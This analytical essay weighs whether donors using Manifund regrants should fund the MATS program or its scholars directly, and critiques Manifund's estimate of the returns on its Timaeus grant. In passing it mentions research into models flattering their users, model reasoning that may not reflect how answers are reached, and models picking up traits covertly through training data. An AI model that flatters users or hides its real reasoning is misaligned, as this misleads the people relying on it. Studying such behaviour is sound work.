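This is a good reason for MATS to look for other large funders, but a weaker one for giving it a few hundred dollars through Manifund. Donors there give general support, so they cannot direct their money to a neglected mentor. Their gifts also offer MATS little protection against losing Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. All other funders combined gave $879,694 in 2025, which would pay for about 21 fellows at $40,800 each, with nothing left for staff.

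## Funding the program or funding its scholars directly

A regrantor who liked what MATS was doing could fund the program or the work of particular scholars. Hubinger did both in 2023. When Manifund introduced its 2025 regrantors, it called his grant to MATS "less exciting to us than grants to his own MATS mentees", who had less money and were less visible.

### Manifund's case for the mentees

Manifund advised regrantors that good grants are often local, small and fast. A local grant goes to someone the regrantor knows about but a large funder such as Open Philanthropy does not, so it is less likely to replace money that funder would have given. "Small" referred to the recipient, because Manifund assumed that an organisation that had raised $1 million or more would have a public record and its own fundraisers, so large funders should already know about it. Speed matters much more to someone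 who needs computing power or a plane ticket this month than to an organisation planning its year.

MATS does badly on all three counts. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.7 million for the Summer 2023 program alone, and running a cohort is the kind of planned expense that Manifund thought larger funders handled better.

But a large funder can know about an organisation and still give it too little, as seems to have happened with MATS in late 2023. Manifund allowed for such cases, warning regrantors not to overthink the first test because Open Philanthropy might lack information or be wrong about a proposal. It has also applied the $1 million test loosely. Apollo Research had already raised $2 million when regrantors backed it, but in 2026 Manifund still counted that grant among its successes, though less exciting than some others.

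Manifund does not appear to have published a fuller review of Hubinger's grant to MATS. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, the full version of Richardson's 2025 review, discusses three regrants that he thought suited the regranting program less well. They were $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI, $250,000 to a publication started by the Center for AI Safety, and $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. One of his worries about SaferAI was that it might lack experienced managers as well as money, so money alone would help less. MATS was a better candidate on that point, because what it lacked in late 2023 was money.

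Chen added a note to the review pointing out that the three grants were large, went to organisations that already had plenty of money, and each came from a single, very busy regrantor. He also wrote that an organisation with a good record can sometimes use an extra dollar better than a new organisation can. That is the best argument for Hubinger's grant to MATS, and Manifund's one sentence about the grant doesn't address it.

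Manifund can pay within a week of a recommendation, but the regrantor may take months to make one. Looking back on the rush of grants at the end of 2023, Manifund thought regrantors could have made the same grants, or slightly better ones, earlier in the year. Chen remembered a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which regrantors all thought each organisation was obviously good but weren't sure who should pay.

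### Three grants to people connected with MATS

| | Ethan Perez's projects | Jesse Hoogland's team | Neel Nanda's scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | summer and October 2023 | August 2023 | May 2026 |
| **Amount** | $400,000 | $143,200 | $19,200 |
| **Regrantors** | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Hubinger, Kidd, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch | Nanda |
| **Paid for** | mainly computing | a six-month research project | two months' pay for each of two scholars |

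Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was supervising four projects with 11 full-time collaborators, eight of them from MATS, according to Manifund's *4 different projects*. The work needed a lot of computing. One project tested whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches an answer. Researchers make the model redo its reasoning many times, sometimes after inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes.

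Perez told Aschenbrenner that a shortage of computing was holding the projects up, and a couple of days later Aschenbrenner gave $200,000. Aschenbrenner, who has since founded the investment firm Situational Awareness, guessed that the scholars were "probably pretty junior" and that much of the benefit might be in what they learned. He gave a lot of weight to Perez's enthusiasm for the projects. In October he added the remaining $200,000 of his budget. By then the first grant had helped produce two submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. One was about whether human feedback teaches models to flatter their users, and the other extended training from human feedback to models that process images.

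Another of the four projects was on debate, in which models argue for and against an answer to help a person judge it. Perez later won a best paper award at ICML 2024 for work on debate. The grant probably helped pay for that research, but neither his profile nor the grant page links the two.

The $400,000 for computing would have paid for about 18 extra places at MATS that winter, at Kidd's figure of $22,400 each. But it's hard to treat these as competing uses of the money, since eight of the people using the computing had come from MATS. Perez also said he might start new projects with the winter cohort, and that those projects would need computing too.

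Funding Hoogland's team was a clearer case of backing people instead of the program. The team wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. This is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially when the network changes abruptly. Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor, gave $100,000 and believed the team was "quite capable of tackling this problem". The other three regrantors then gave money too, including $20,000 from Kidd. The team became Timaeus, which has published numerous papers on the subject and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Richardson concluded that the approach had proved worth pursuing, but admitted to having only a shallow understanding of it.

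Hoogland said that the money let the team start months earlier and that public backing from regrantors probably helped it win later grants. The second claim is harder to check. In its Manifund proposal, the team reported that it had secured no other money but had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave it $455,000 later that year. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. If so, the regrantors spent the price of about six MATS places mostly on letting the team start a few months earlier.

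Nanda's grant paid two of his own scholars to work on a paper about subliminal learning, in which one AI model picks up traits from another through training data that seems unrelated to them. In Manifund's *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning*, Nanda said the grant covered a period when the main program wasn't funding them. He paid them at MATS's rates, or $4,800 a month each. He acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest, since he had supervised the paper, but said that he did not profit financially and that his standard for mentoring people was noticeably higher than his standard for funding them. He thought the paper gave a satisfying explanation of the phenomenon, but it had not yet been published when he wrote, so his opinion was the only evidence of the result.

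This grant fits Manifund's advice best because it was small, it filled a gap between other funding, and Nanda knew the work better than any foundation could. He had made a similar choice in 2024, when he regranted $16,047, about 320 times his token gift to the program, to cover four MATS scholars' computing costs.

### Did the Timaeus grant grow 53-fold?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates the return on donations to Timaeus, Manifund's favourite example, by treating it as a startup and its donors as investors. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would be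 worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting in its entire history.

The 20% is a guess, but it isn't obviously generous, since four of the seven founding team members Resolution lists are from Timaeus. The $160 million is more of a problem because $52 million of it depends on hiring targets and computing needs, according to *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* on the news site NeuronFeed. Counting only the other $108 million gives a 36-fold return and a stake of just under $5.2 million, so the grant would no longer quite cover the regranting budget.

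Manifund also left out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of the company. Manifund assumed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year. If that fraction was 20%, the 2023 investors would have kept about half of their original share after new rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their return would be about 27-fold, even with the full $160 million.

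A more basic objection is that the calculation counts the money Timaeus raised and leaves out what it achieved with that money. A $160 million grant shows that Coefficient Giving thought highly of Resolution's plans, but Resolution still has to carry them out. The method also favours organisations that start small. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.4 million for MATS in November 2023, and MATS received $20.9 million in cash in 2025. The same arithmetic gives a 2023 gift to MATS at most a sixfold return, simply because MATS was already much larger. It doesn't measure which organisation did more good per dollar.

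Manifund also chose Timaeus because it had done well. Manifund argues that a few big successes can justify a program of risky grants, which is reasonable if the estimate is meant to defend regranting as a whole. But a regrantor choosing between MATS and a promising scholar in 2023 did not know which scholars would succeed as Hoogland did. To learn which option was better, Manifund would need to follow up all its grants to MATS scholars, including the disappointing ones, and compare their results with those of funding extra places at MATS.

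Even Timaeus has had a less impressive grant. It later asked for $670,000 on Manifund and received $80,680, according to Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). It did not attempt one of the four projects it had proposed and never built the detector planned for another, though work on the other two fed into papers. Other funders, including Coefficient Giving and the UK government's AI Security Institute, kept Timaeus running. By then it was well enough known to raise money elsewhere, which is roughly what one would expect from Manifund's argument.

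At the end of the 2026 post, Manifund wrote that the first donation to MATS was worth "orders of magnitude more" than an extra one today. Hubinger's grant came between the two, after MATS had already run several cohorts.

### What regrantors owed to MATS

Some of the private knowledge that Manifund values in its regrantors came from MATS. Hubinger knew Hoogland through the program, as Nanda did his two scholars. Hobbhahn gave $2,000 to a researcher after discussing the project with him at a MATS presentation day. When Kidd became a regrantor in 2023, Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* said Kidd's role at MATS was why Kidd knew so many up-and-coming people. Hoogland has called MATS the turning point that set him up to become a safety researcher.

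If donors had stopped funding MATS and funded only its best scholars directly, regrantors would soon have had fewer scholars to choose from. Direct grants also make a place at MATS more valuable, by paying for computing or supporting people through a gap in funding. MATS and Manifund both deserve some credit for Timaeus, but a donor shouldn't credit each with all of its success.

This is a strong argument for MATS to exist but a much weaker one for giving it another $20,000. Hubinger had met Hoogland before the Manifund page opened, and large funders were paying for most of the program. An extra gift would have added perhaps one scholar, who might not have impressed a mentor with a grantmaking budget.

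However, direct grants favour scholars whose mentors are regrantors or know one, a drawback that Manifund leaves out of its argument. Regrantors may never hear of an equally good scholar whose mentor is less connected. MATS chooses from open applications, so extra places there can reach people no regrantor has met.

### What regrantors did next

Regrantors have since behaved much as Manifund hoped. Manifund lists 146 regrants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2 million in total, and about half were for $5,000 or less. None went to the MATS program, and only Nanda's $19,200 regrant has MATS in its title. Kidd's Manifund account shows no later regrant to the program as of early November 2026.

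But regrantors still funded organisations. Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five of them. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000, and Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers, received $115,000. Together these three received about 30% of the money. Two of Lightcone's supporters said it had trouble getting money from the usual funders, and a supporter of Apart said something similar about groups like it. MATS had no such trouble, which probably explains better than size does why regrantors treated it differently.

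For 2026, Manifund wanted at least $2 million for regranting and preferably $5 million. The larger sum would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start with and another 20 people $50,000 each. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* includes Kidd, Hubinger, Hume, Nanda, Perez and Hoogland, though not everyone on the list had agreed. Manifund praised Nanda in particular for finding grants through his mentoring. If these people had more money to regrant, they would probably make more grants to MATS scholars and give little or nothing to MATS itself.

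Manifund expects employees of AI companies to give a great deal to AI safety soon, and thinks there are too few good opportunities for them to fund. That could be a reason to train more researchers through MATS, but donors no longer need Manifund to fund MATS. Manifund is more useful to them for grants to independent researchers, people changing careers and new organisations, where it can handle contracts, payments and fiscal sponsorship.
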